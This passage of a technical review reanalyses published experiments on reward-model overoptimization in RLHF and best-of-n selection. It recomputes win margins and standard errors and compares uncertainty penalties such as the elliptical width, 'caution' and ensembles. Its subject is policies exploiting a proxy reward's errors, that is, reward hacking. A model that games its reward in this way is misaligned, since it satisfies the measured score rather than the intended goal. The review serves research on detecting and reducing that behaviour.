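GPT-4 judged every pair of responses twice, once in each order, because its verdicts often depended on which response came first. If it picked the same response both times, that verdict counted. If its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided.

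The paper doesn't report how many comparisons people had to decide, but a closely related study allows a rough estimate. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on AdvPO, followed almost the same procedure with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They published GPT-4's verdicts separately and counted its contradictions as ties. Against PPO, 49% of the summarization comparisons and about 68% of the HH comparisons were ties. If AdvPO's comparisons were similar, people decided roughly half of them on TL;DR and two thirds on HH. In that case, the results depend less on GPT-4's judgments than the description "GPT-4 evaluation" suggests.

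The comparisons involve five methods:

- PPO is the plain version with a KL penalty.
- PPO-ref also subtracts the reward of a reference response, with no measure of uncertainty.
- LWUN-s subtracts a sample-wise penalty based on the elliptical width.
- AdvPO-noRef trains against the worst plausible reward head but has no references.
- AdvPO has both the adversary and the references.

The table gives the win margin, which is the percentage of prompts the first method won minus the percentage it lost, with a standard error calculated from the published win and loss rates.

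| Comparison | HH margin | Standard error | TL;DR margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWUN-s over PPO | 6.5 | 5.5 | 20 | 8.7 |
| AdvPO over PPO | 11 | 5.0 | 57 | 7.8 |
| AdvPO over PPO-ref | 10 | 5.4 | 16 | 9.6 |
| AdvPO over LWUN-s | 11.5 | 5.4 | 37 | 9.1 |
| AdvPO over AdvPO-noRef | 6 | 5.8 | 57 | 7.6 |

(For AdvPO over PPO-ref on HH, the published win and loss rates actually differ by 10.5, although the paper prints 10.)

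### Which margins stand out from noise

Zhang and colleagues report no error bars for these results, citing the cost of human labeling. But the win and loss rates are enough to calculate them. Score each prompt as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The margin is the average of these scores, and its standard error is

√( (w + l − (w − l)²) / n )

where w and l are the win and loss rates as fractions and n is the number of prompts. For AdvPO against PPO on HH, w is 0.31, l is 0.20 and n is 200, which gives 0.050, or 5 points. This is a paired calculation, since both policies answer the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model evaluation, recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors whenever a study compares models.

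A margin is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. On HH, AdvPO's margins over PPO and LWUN-s are just above this threshold, at 2.2 and 2.1 standard errors. Its margin over PPO-ref is slightly below it, and the other two are close to one standard error. On TL;DR, every margin is significant except the one over PPO-ref, whose 95% interval runs from about −3 to 35.

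With ten margins in the table, one or two could pass by luck. A stricter threshold that allows for ten comparisons is about 2.8 standard errors. Only AdvPO's margins over PPO, LWUN-s and AdvPO-noRef on TL;DR reach it.

Even these standard errors are probably too small, because they cover only the choice of prompts. Other annotators might have voted differently, and a second training run might have produced a better or worse policy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. At the upper end of that range, the true standard errors would be 2.5 times as large. The two 57-point margins would still be statistically significant, but the 37-point margin would not.

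### How much comes from the reference responses

The largest effects all involve references. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat both AdvPO-noRef and plain PPO by 57 points. Without references, AdvPO seems to lose almost all of its lead over PPO.

The preprint confirms this directly. It includes two rows that Zhang and colleagues left out of the NeurIPS version, in which AdvPO-noRef competes with PPO and with LWUN-s. AdvPO-noRef beat PPO by only 6 points on TL;DR and 7 on HH. Together the two versions make it possible to look at the adversary and the references separately:

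| Change | HH margin | TL;DR margin |
|---|---|---|
| Add the adversary, without references | 7 ± 5.7 | 6 ± 9.1 |
| Add the adversary, with references | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 16 ± 9.6 |
| Add references, with the adversary | 6 ± 5.8 | 57 ± 7.6 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors. All four margins for adding the adversary are positive, but none reaches two standard errors. Their precision-weighted average is about 9 points, with a standard error of about 3.4. So the adversary probably helps, but by much less than the headline 57 points.

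The results don't include a direct comparison of PPO-ref with PPO, which would show what references achieve without an uncertainty penalty. The other results suggest that references have a large effect on TL;DR. AdvPO won 75% and lost 18% against PPO, but won 55% and lost 39% against PPO-ref. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that, ignoring ties, PPO-ref's win rate against PPO would exceed its loss rate by almost 50 percentage points.

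Shen and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing one. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the supervised model and subtracted their average reward from the policy's reward. They did not measure uncertainty, but their policy beat PPO by 28 points on the same summarization task. The published percentages for that comparison add up to 103, though GPT-4's verdicts alone give a margin of 27. The margin on harmlessness prompts from HH was 17.7 points.

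Subtracting a reference reward works surprisingly well, given that it changes the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount and so should not favor any of them. But PPO's critic learns slowly and imperfectly, and the subtraction removes much of the variation between prompts from the start. Shen and colleagues list lower variance among the benefits. They also divide rewards by a running standard deviation. The subtraction would shrink that deviation, so differences between responses to the same prompt would count for more relative to the KL penalty.

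Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction penalizes uncertainty implicitly, and prove this for a simplified case where every reward is 0 or 1. The expected difference from the baseline shrinks on prompts where the reward model often errs, so those prompts influence training less. This effect applies to whole prompts, however, and requires neither a data matrix nor a width. If it explains the gains, a developer could get much of AdvPO's benefit from ordinary PPO with a few extra samples per prompt.

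On HH, references added only 6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, since HH's preferred responses are noisy while TL;DR's are good. That is plausible, but it also means that AdvPO on TL;DR had good summaries of the posts in its training prompts, which PPO lacked during policy training. A further control would be to fine-tune the starting model on those summaries and then run plain PPO.

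Length could also contribute. The annotators' instructions for TL;DR favored the more concise summary, and the preprint mentions that reward models tend to overrate long responses. If PPO's summaries grew longer during training, references of normal length would have discouraged this. Neither version reports the length of the policies' responses, so this is a guess.

### Does the shared adversary beat a sample-wise penalty?

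AdvPO beat LWUN-s by 11.5 points on HH and 37 on TL;DR, but it used references and LWUN-s did not, so these margins are not a fair test of the lemma that a shared worst-case head is less conservative and therefore better. In the preprint, AdvPO-noRef, which also works without references, beat LWUN-s by 6 points on HH (standard error 5.0) and 7 on TL;DR (standard error 9.8). The weighted average is about 6 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is compatible with no difference. Adding references to LWUN-s would also have made the comparison fair, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such a version.

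The main evidence for the sample-wise penalty itself is LWUN-s's margin over PPO on TL;DR, which fell from 43.6 points in the preprint to 20 in the NeurIPS version. LWUN-s won 70.3% of the comparisons and lost 26.7% in the preprint. In the NeurIPS version it won 50% and lost 30%, and ties rose from 3% to 20%. The HH result is identical in both versions. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the TL;DR change, which could reflect a new training run, new prompts or new judgments.

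The smaller figure fits better with the other results. AdvPO-noRef beat LWUN-s by 7 points and PPO by 6, which suggests that LWUN-s and PPO were about equally good. A margin of 20 with a standard error of 8.7 conflicts mildly with that, and a margin of 43.6 conflicts strongly. Whichever figure is right, the margin differed by more than 20 points between two versions of the same experiment, so a single TL;DR margin is weak evidence.

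### Tuning, checkpoints and repeated runs

The KL penalty makes PPO a fairer baseline here than in the gold-reward test, but the checkpoint rules still favored AdvPO, because only its rule excluded policies whose uncertainty kept rising. The same rule would work for PPO, since the width can be computed without training with it. A developer could run plain PPO, track the average width and keep the last checkpoint before it climbs. Miao and colleagues had some success with a similar stopping rule based on their own distance measure. If PPO stopped this way matched AdvPO, the width would still be useful for monitoring training, but it wouldn't need to be part of the reward.

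Zhang and colleagues also tried four sizes of the confidence ellipsoid for AdvPO but describe no comparable search over PPO's KL coefficient, so AdvPO had more chances to find a good setting. A sweep over that coefficient would have given PPO a similar number of attempts and shown whether a stronger KL penalty could have the same effect as the adversary.

Finally, the win rates come from one round of labeling and apparently from one trained policy per method. Training runs with different random seeds can vary a lot. When Ono and colleagues trained policies three times each in a similar setting, the standard deviation of the win rate was as high as 7 points for some methods. Without ties, a 7-point change in win rate changes the margin by 14 points. AdvPO's HH margins over PPO, PPO-ref, LWUN-s and AdvPO-noRef are all smaller than 14 points.

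Ono and colleagues also made the two checks missing from the AdvPO experiments, but on their own method, SignCert-PO. On TL;DR, its final gold reward was higher than plain training reached at any point, so stopping plain training at its peak would not have matched it. SignCert-PO also beat plain training at two of the three KL coefficients they tried. At the smallest coefficient, the gold reward collapsed under both methods, so a method that beats early stopping may still need a KL penalty.

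## Choosing among sampled responses by a lower confidence bound

Best-of-n selection tests an uncertainty penalty more cleanly than PPO does. The language model stays fixed, so the result doesn't depend on a critic, learning rate or choice of checkpoint, and a developer can try many radii on the same saved responses. The penalty still adds little computation, since computing 512 widths takes about as much as running a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a single token. Few researchers have run this test, and the closest experiment found only a small gain.

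### How selection favors errors

Suppose a language model writes n equally good responses to a prompt. Their scores differ only by the reward model's errors, so best-of-n picks the response with the largest error in its favor. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest one averages at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use this classical bound in their analysis in *From Curiosity to Caution*. The actual average is about 1.0 standard deviation for n = 4, 2.3 for n = 64 and 3.0 for n = 512, where the bound is 3.5.

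Real responses also differ in quality. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 512 responses scores about 4.3 above average, and half of that difference comes from quality. Gold reward then keeps rising with n, as Gao and colleagues showed for well-behaved noise. It falls only if responses with larger errors tend to be worse.

For example, suppose 98% of responses have a true reward of 0 and a score error with standard deviation 0.5, while the other 2% are unusual, with a true reward of −1 and an error with standard deviation 2. Four samples rarely include an unusual response, but 512 samples include about ten. The best of those ten scores about 2.1, and the best ordinary response scores about 1.5, so best-of-n usually picks an unusual response even though its true reward is lower. Subtracting one standard deviation from every score lowers the best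 unusual score to about 0.1 and the best ordinary score to about 1.0, so an ordinary response usually wins.

Standard evaluations of reward models miss this problem because, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out, they average over a region from which no response is ever selected.

### The pessimistic rule

Pessimistic best-of-n changes only the last step of ordinary selection:

1. Sample n responses to the prompt.
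2. Compute each response's reward and final embedding.
3. Subtract the radius b times the elliptical width from each reward.
4. Return the response with the highest result.

The table shows how the choice among four responses depends on b.

| Response | Reward | Width | Lower bound, b = 1 | Lower bound, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −1.9 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
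| D | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Ordinary selection picks B. With b = 1, the winner is D, which scores almost as high and is much less uncertain. With b = 5, the winner is C, the response with the lowest reward, because the uncertainty penalty now outweighs the differences in reward.

As in PPO, a penalty that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect. For example, adding 0.5 to all four widths would not change the choice.

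A shared source of uncertainty can also hide real differences between candidates. Perpendicular components of a width combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a shared perpendicular component of length 2 would raise the widths of B and D from 0.9 and 0.3 to 2.19 and 2.02. With b = 1, B would again be selected. This is a practical reason to measure widths from a reference vector. In best-of-n, the average embedding of the n candidates is a convenient choice.

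Whether b has to grow with n depends on how the errors arise. In the example with unusual responses, the errors are independent. With 25,000 samples, the best unusual response would score about 3.1 after the penalty and the best ordinary one about 1.5, so a penalty of one standard deviation would no longer be enough. The elliptical bound assumes that all errors come from one wrong reward head. If the ellipsoid contains the true head, the bound holds for every possible response, regardless of how many the developer samples. This guarantee requires a much larger radius, as the next experiment illustrates.

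### Liu, Lu and Sun's model of annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, came closest to testing the elliptical width in best-of-n. Their reward model also estimates how reliable each annotator is. An annotator with characteristics x prefers response y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

σ( s(x) · (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) )

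where s(x) is the annotator's reliability. If the reward gap is 1, an annotator with s = 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, and one with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. An annotator with s = 0 guesses, and one with a negative s tends to pick the worse response.

The reward and the reliability are both linear in known features. They are hard to fit jointly because they are multiplied together, so the training algorithm alternates, updating the reward head and then the reliability weights.

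The 42,306 comparisons came from PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The 2,048-dimensional embeddings came from OPT-1.3B, a pretrained language model. Annotators who were somewhat familiar with language models had a reliability 0.203 higher than the baseline group, while those unsure whether they had ever used one directly were 0.079 below their baseline. "Reliability" here means agreement with a single shared reward, so someone with consistent but unusual tastes would look unreliable.

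### How their interval uses the embeddings

The interval is a form of the elliptical width. Its matrix starts from the average over comparisons of

σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · s(x)² · (e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)′

where m is the reward gap multiplied by the annotator's reliability. This is the difference matrix with logistic weights, except that each comparison also counts in proportion to the square of the annotator's reliability. Liu and colleagues then subtract a correction for having estimated the reliabilities from the same data, which widens the intervals. Calling the result J, the lower bound is

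r(x,y) − q · √( e′ J⁻¹ e / n )

where n is now the number of comparisons and q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Pessimistic best-of-n picks the response with the highest lower bound.

In simulations with three features, 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. This is good coverage, but the test was easy because the simulated data followed the model exactly.

They also prove that the pessimistic choice falls short of the best candidate by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof requires q to be large enough for the ellipsoid to contain the true head. With 2,048 features, 95% confidence requires a q of about 46 instead of 1.96, which is correct for one response chosen in advance but not for one selected from many by its lower bound. If errors were independent, about 13 of 512 candidates would have a true reward below their lower bound, and selection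 favors those candidates.

Another problem is that the widths may hardly differ between responses. Liu and colleagues report 95% intervals for the reward difference between two film reviews and between two Bloody Mary recipes, one of which includes invented messages from strangers. The intervals extend 1.161 and 1.162 on either side of their estimates. Two pairs are weak evidence, but we would expect near-equal widths when raw embeddings share a large component and the method subtracts no reference vector.

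These intervals also treat the errors of the two rewards as independent, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers. But both rewards come from the same estimated head, so their errors are linked. By this method, even two identical answers would have an uncertain difference in reward.

### What pessimism gained

For the best-of-n test, Liu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 805 AlpacaFarm prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The gold model was Eurus-RM-7B, an independently trained reward model. The table gives the average gold reward of the selected answers.

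| Candidates | Plain best-of-n | Pessimistic best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The penalty improved results at every sample size, by 1.7 to 5.7 points, but it did not prevent overoptimization. With or without it, performance peaked at 40 candidates and then fell about 50 points by 128. Stopping at 40 would have gained roughly ten times as much as the penalty did.

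They also added the lower bound to three other selection rules, which penalize a response's KL divergence from the language model, its Wasserstein distance from the language model's usual output, or its shortness. Across all four rules, including the plain one, the lower bound scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. The paper gives no error bars, and comparisons at different candidate counts probably reuse the same 128 answers, so the 20 results are far from independent. With 128 candidates, the Wasserstein rule without the lower bound scored 342.5, 98 points above plain selection. In this experiment, favoring typical responses was far more effective than penalizing uncertain rewards.

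### Other tests of the width

Few other tests can be compared with this one. Zhang and colleagues used PPO for their comparisons of the elliptical width. The literature review in *RewardUQ* cites only one paper for pessimistic best-of-n, by Liu and colleagues. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists two other approaches, one combining probabilistic reward heads with ensembles and the other from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* by Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024).

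Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network, as well as to the reward head. The variance of a response's reward is g′Σg, where g contains the derivatives of the reward with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is the approximate covariance of those weights. If only the head were uncertain, g would be the final embedding, and the standard deviation would be the Laplace form of the elliptical width. Including the adapters also captures some uncertainty about the embeddings.

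Their proxy had 70 million parameters, the language model 1.4 billion and the gold model 7 billion. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and ranked each prompt's responses by penalized reward. They could then calculate the expected gold reward for every smaller sample size n from the same ranking. For example, the top response is selected whenever it is among the n drawn, which happens with probability n/12,500.

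Without a penalty, gold reward eventually fell as n grew. The uncertainty penalty raised gold reward considerably, and worked about equally well whether it used the standard deviation or the variance. The results appear only as graphs, so the exact gain is unclear. They are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, but the proxy was a hundred times smaller than the gold model and made many errors that the penalty could correct. The experiment also doesn't show whether uncertainty in the head alone would have been enough.

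### Penalizing what a second network cannot predict

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity without a matrix. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the features from one hidden layer of a frozen reward model. The training data are the language model's own responses to ordinary prompts, without preference labels. The network's prediction error should be larger on unusual responses than on typical ones, so the squared error serves as the penalty.

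The method reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning idea that rewards a system for reaching states that a network predicts badly. The extra computation at selection time is of the same order as that needed to score the response.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The true reward was whether the answer was correct. The prediction network was trained only on responses to GSM8K (school mathematics problems), so MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult tasks outside mathematics) tested whether the penalty carries over to new material. The table gives percent accuracy with 512 candidates, with the highest accuracy at any number of candidates in parentheses.

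| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates by 9.6 points. Most of that gain reverses overoptimization, since plain selection reached 79.3% with the best number of candidates. The combined method still finished 1.8 points above that, without a search for the best number. Its final accuracy was 1.5 points below its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe it as improving steadily with the number of candidates.

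On the other two benchmarks, the penalty did better alone than combined with the reward. On BIG-Bench Hard, including the reward halved accuracy at 512 candidates. The penalty contains no estimate of quality, and selecting by it alone picks the response whose features are easiest to predict. Its success therefore shows how misleading the reward model was on these tasks, not that the penalty had corrected the reward.

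### Why caution worked on GSM8K

Formatting explains part of the gain. The GSM8K prompt asked for a last line giving the final number after a row of hash marks. In one example, the reward model gave a long, wrong answer without that line one of its highest scores among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Most of the training responses probably followed the format, so a response without the line looks unusual. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easy problems the penalty filters out badly formatted responses. Discarding those responses before ordinary selection would have shown how much of the gain came from filtering out bad formatting alone.

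The choice of features also mattered. The experimenters varied the penalty's weight in the score from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). With reward-model features, accuracy at 512 candidates rose from 71.2% at weight 0 to 81.0% at weight 0.8, then dipped to 79.8% at weight 1. When the network was instead trained to predict the output of a randomly initialized network, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

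Prediction networks with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of the lightweight versions, but their final accuracy was lower (78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). If a network predicts unusual responses as well as familiar ones, its error can't distinguish between them. The elliptical width avoids this problem because more data shrinks it only in the directions the data cover.

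### What the linear theorem covers

The theorem behind caution concerns a simplified problem. Responses are vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is a linear function that depends only on features in some small subspace. The proxy reward is also linear, and it is exactly right inside the subspace but may be arbitrarily wrong outside it. The prediction network has learned everything about vectors inside the subspace, so its error is close to a response's distance from the subspace.

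Plain best-of-n then loses a fixed fraction of the best achievable reward. If the true and false parts of the score have equal variance, it gets about 71% of the maximum, however large n is. With a large enough penalty, the shortfall stays below a constant while the maximum grows with n, so the fraction lost tends to zero.

The same theorem applies almost exactly to the elliptical width. If the training embeddings all lie in the subspace and cover it well, the data matrix M is large inside the subspace and equal to the regularizer λ outside it. A response's width is then nearly its distance from the subspace divided by √λ. With real data, width and caution differ more, because the width comes from preference comparisons, while caution measures only how typical a response is of the language model.

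The theorem gives limited support to either method. The true reward of plain selection never falls in this problem, so the theorem does not explain the declines in the experiments. It also assumes a randomly initialized target network, the kind that helped little in practice.

More importantly, the advantage may appear only at enormous n. Suppose responses vary equally in 100 directions outside the subspace. Their distances from it average about 10 and vary by only about 0.7, so a response's distance is almost no help in telling whether its reward is too high. With 512 candidates and the smallest penalty the theorem allows, the selected response has a true reward of about 1.9, compared with 2.15 for plain selection, because the penalty mostly adds noise. The penalty becomes useful when a few responses are far more unusual than the rest, as in the earlier example where 2% of responses had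 errors four times as large.

### Staying close to the language model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how strongly selection can favor any response, without estimating each response's uncertainty. In their analysis, the reward has an average squared error of ε² over the language model's ordinary responses. Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as common as it is under ordinary sampling, so the average squared error among selected responses can be as high as nε², and the average error as high as √n · ε.

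Suppose a response with probability 1/512 has a reward that is too high by 1, and every other reward is exact. The average squared error is only 0.002. But if the error makes that response rank first, best-of-512 returns it 63% of the time.

Increasing n makes best-of-n more likely to find a good response, but also more likely to find the reward model's errors. With the best choice of n, the shortfall that Huang and colleagues can guarantee for best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. Making the reward model eight times as accurate would therefore reduce best-of-n's guaranteed shortfall only by a factor of four.

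Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to return each response with probability

π₀(y|x) · max( 0, (r(x,y) − t)/β )

where π₀ is the language model, β sets the amount of caution, and the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. It works in two stages:

1. Sample n responses, score them, and use the scores to estimate t.
2. Sample new responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its reward above t, returning the first one accepted.

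For the four responses A to D, with β = 0.25, the threshold is about 1.97. The probabilities are then 63% for B, 33% for D, 3% for A and zero for C. B is still the most likely choice, even though its reward is the least certain, because the method ignores widths. The method protects by spreading the probability over several good candidates.

Extra samples only bring the method closer to this fixed distribution, so beyond a certain n they do not strengthen the optimization. Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β the shortfall is proportional to ε, and that this guarantee does not weaken as n grows. On GSM8K, with the same OpenAssistant reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their method did not decline.

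Yu and colleagues, including Adam Block, who also worked on this method, consider it too conservative in practice because it restricts all departures from the language model equally, including those that lead to better answers. They note that it seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. When they added caution to the method on GSM8K, accuracy was about as stable as with caution alone.

A simpler way to spread the probability is soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but makes higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, choosing among 75 candidates. Favoring high scores too strongly led to picking candidates whose scores were overestimated, while favoring them too weakly wasted useful scores. No single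 setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

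## Comparison with reward-model ensembles in results and cost

Ensembles are the main alternative to the elliptical width. A developer trains several reward models on the same preference data and treats their disagreement about a response as its uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues proposed the width as a replacement that needs less compute, and it does. It is less clear whether the width works better, because most published comparisons set it against ensembles of smaller or weaker reward models.

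### How ensemble penalties work

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn several scores into one reward:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) uses the average minus a multiple of the variance of the scores.

Suppose three reward models score response A at 2, 2 and 5, and response B at 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7. The table shows the resulting rewards.

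| Response | Mean | Worst case | UWO, coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The mean favors A because one model scores it far higher than the others do, while the other two rules favor B. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean is not conservative, because a policy can exploit one model's mistake even if the others are accurate.

Worst-case optimization has no coefficient to tune, but it penalizes uncertainty more heavily as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of five is 1.16 below it. The sample-wise elliptical penalty applies the same idea to infinitely many members, giving each response the lowest reward that any head in the ellipsoid assigns.

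Coste and colleagues ran gold-reward tests with clean labels and with 25% label noise, which simulates disagreement between human annotators. The conservative rules reduced overoptimization in both cases.

### Errors that the members share

Later in 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues described the main weakness of ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. In Ono and colleagues' summary, a policy can still exploit a spurious feature if all members of the ensemble reward it. If all three models had given response A a score of 5, the variance would be zero and the lowest score would be 5, so none of the three rules would lower its reward.

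Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons. Often they differ only in the random seed. Researchers have also varied the pretraining seed, which should make the members more independent, but repeating pretraining takes far more compute than repeating any other stage.

Small ensembles can also agree by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the measured variance is less than a tenth of its true value about 10% of the time with three members and about 2% of the time with five. The measured standard deviation of these responses is less than a third of its true value, and optimization will tend to find them if their scores are high. The elliptical width has no sampling noise of this kind because it comes from a formula.

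### Cheaper ensembles

Yuanzhao Zhai and colleagues reduced the resources an ensemble needs by using LoRA adapters on one frozen network, with each adapter acting as a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues report that Zhai's team considered the members of ordinary LoRA ensembles too similar and added a training term to make them differ more.

An ensemble can use even fewer computing resources if several reward heads share the whole network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters. Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three heads reduced this problem and reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. They also needed only one epoch of training, compared with three for each separate model.

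Other evidence is less favorable. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by a different team, also led by a Zhang, that tested low-compute ensembles in best-of-n selection. LoRA ensembles did about as well as full ensembles, but last-layer ensembles helped only a little.

In theory, several heads may add little if the embeddings are frozen, because the preference loss is then convex in the head. Heads that start from different weights converge in the directions the data constrain and stay different only in the others. *RewardUQ* preserves some disagreement between ensemble members by adding a loss term that pulls each one towards its own starting weights.

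Even then, the ensemble can understate uncertainty where data are plentiful. In ordinary regression, the simplest case to calculate, consider a direction along which the data matrix M is 100 times its regularizer λ. The members' disagreement shrinks to a hundredth of its initial size, but the elliptical width shrinks only to a tenth. The members agree too closely because they all fit the same labels, errors included. If each member instead trains on labels with fresh random noise of the right size, the average disagreement of many members matches the width exactly. An ensemble of linear heads then gives a noisy estimate of a width that a formula gives directly.

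### The 2024 comparisons

Zhang and colleagues built one ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models and another of five LoRA adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried two versions of the LoRA ensemble and reported the better one for each dataset. The NeurIPS version of their paper adds an ensemble of three full 7-billion-parameter models and a version of the small ensemble with reference responses.

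All the ensembles used a sample-wise penalty. They were compared with AdvPO and with LWUN-s, the sample-wise penalty based on the elliptical width. The table shows the win margins in percentage points, based on the same mixture of GPT-4 and human judgments as the comparisons with PPO. The standard errors again come from the published win and loss rates.

| Comparison | HH margin | Standard error | TL;DR margin | Standard error |
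|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWUN-s over three 3B models | 8.5 | 5.9 | 38 | 8.7 |
| AdvPO over three 3B models | 12.5 | 6.0 | 57 | 8.0 |
| AdvPO over three 3B models with references | 16.5 | 5.3 | 57 | 7.9 |
| AdvPO over three 7B models | 7.4 | about 5 | 27 | 9.3 |
| AdvPO over five LoRA adapters | 46.5 | 5.6 | 68 | 7.3 |

(The standard error for the 7B ensemble on HH is approximate. With 200 prompts, every rate would be a multiple of 0.5%, but the published rates are 29.3%, 48.8% and 21.9%, so this comparison must have used a different number of prompts.)

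AdvPO beat plain PPO by 11 points on HH and 57 on TL;DR, and beat the small ensemble by almost exactly the same margins. The small ensemble therefore did about as well as plain PPO, which has no uncertainty penalty.

The LoRA ensemble did much worse than that on HH. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, AdvPO's results against plain PPO and the LoRA ensemble imply that plain PPO would beat the ensemble in about 69% of comparisons that aren't ties. A penalty with a small enough coefficient should do little harm, so this ensemble probably had poor reward models or a badly chosen coefficient. The 46.5-point margin is therefore weak evidence about LoRA ensembles in general.

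The ensemble of three 7B models was the strongest. The same calculation implies that it would beat plain PPO in about 70% of decided comparisons on TL;DR and 54% on HH. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it directly with LWUN-s, which would have been the best test of disagreement against the width, since both use sample-wise penalties without references. The indirect estimate is a near tie, with the ensemble winning about 55% on TL;DR and 52% on HH. Matching an ensemble of three full-size models would be a good result for a measure that needs so little compute, but these estimates are too noisy to establish that LWUN-s does so.

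Much of AdvPO's lead over the 7B ensemble on TL;DR probably comes from its use of references. AdvPO beat the version without references by 57 points there, and the 7B ensemble by only 27. This implies that the ensemble would beat AdvPO without references in about 71% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. On HH, the two would be about equal.

### Why matching total size handicaps the ensemble

Three 3B models have 9 billion parameters in total, slightly more than one 7B model. Zhang and colleagues chose this size so that the two methods would need roughly equal computing resources. But with the ensemble, the policy trains on the average score of three weaker reward models, so the methods differ in both reward quality and how they measure uncertainty.

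Comparing the versions with references gives a rough idea of how much the weaker reward models matter. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat PPO-ref, which used one 7B reward model and no penalty, by 16 points, and beat the small ensemble with references by 57. One good reward model without a penalty was apparently much better than three weaker ones with a penalty. Testing an ensemble of 7B models with references would have shown whether the gap disappears with larger members.

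The uncertainty measurements have a similar problem. Across checkpoints in the gold-reward test, the correlation between uncertainty and the gap between gold and proxy reward was as follows:

| Measure | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptical width | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

Increasing the small ensemble to five members did not fix its failure on TL;DR, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the size of the reward models matters more than their number. Another possible reason is that the policy apparently trained against a single 7B proxy, which is also the model the width was computed from. If so, disagreement among the 3B models could predict their own errors well but still fail to predict those of the 7B proxy.

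Based on the equal-size comparison, a developer with enough memory for about 9 billion reward-model parameters seems better off with one large model and an elliptical uncertainty estimate than with three small models. Finding out which uncertainty measure is better would require an experiment that keeps the reward the same and changes only the penalty.

### What each method costs

For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the 16.8 million entries of M⁻¹ take 67 MB in 32-bit numbers. Each extra reward model takes about 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, roughly 200 times as much.

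| Method | Extra memory | Extra training | Extra work per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical width | 67 MB | None, but one pass over the training data | 17 million multiplications |
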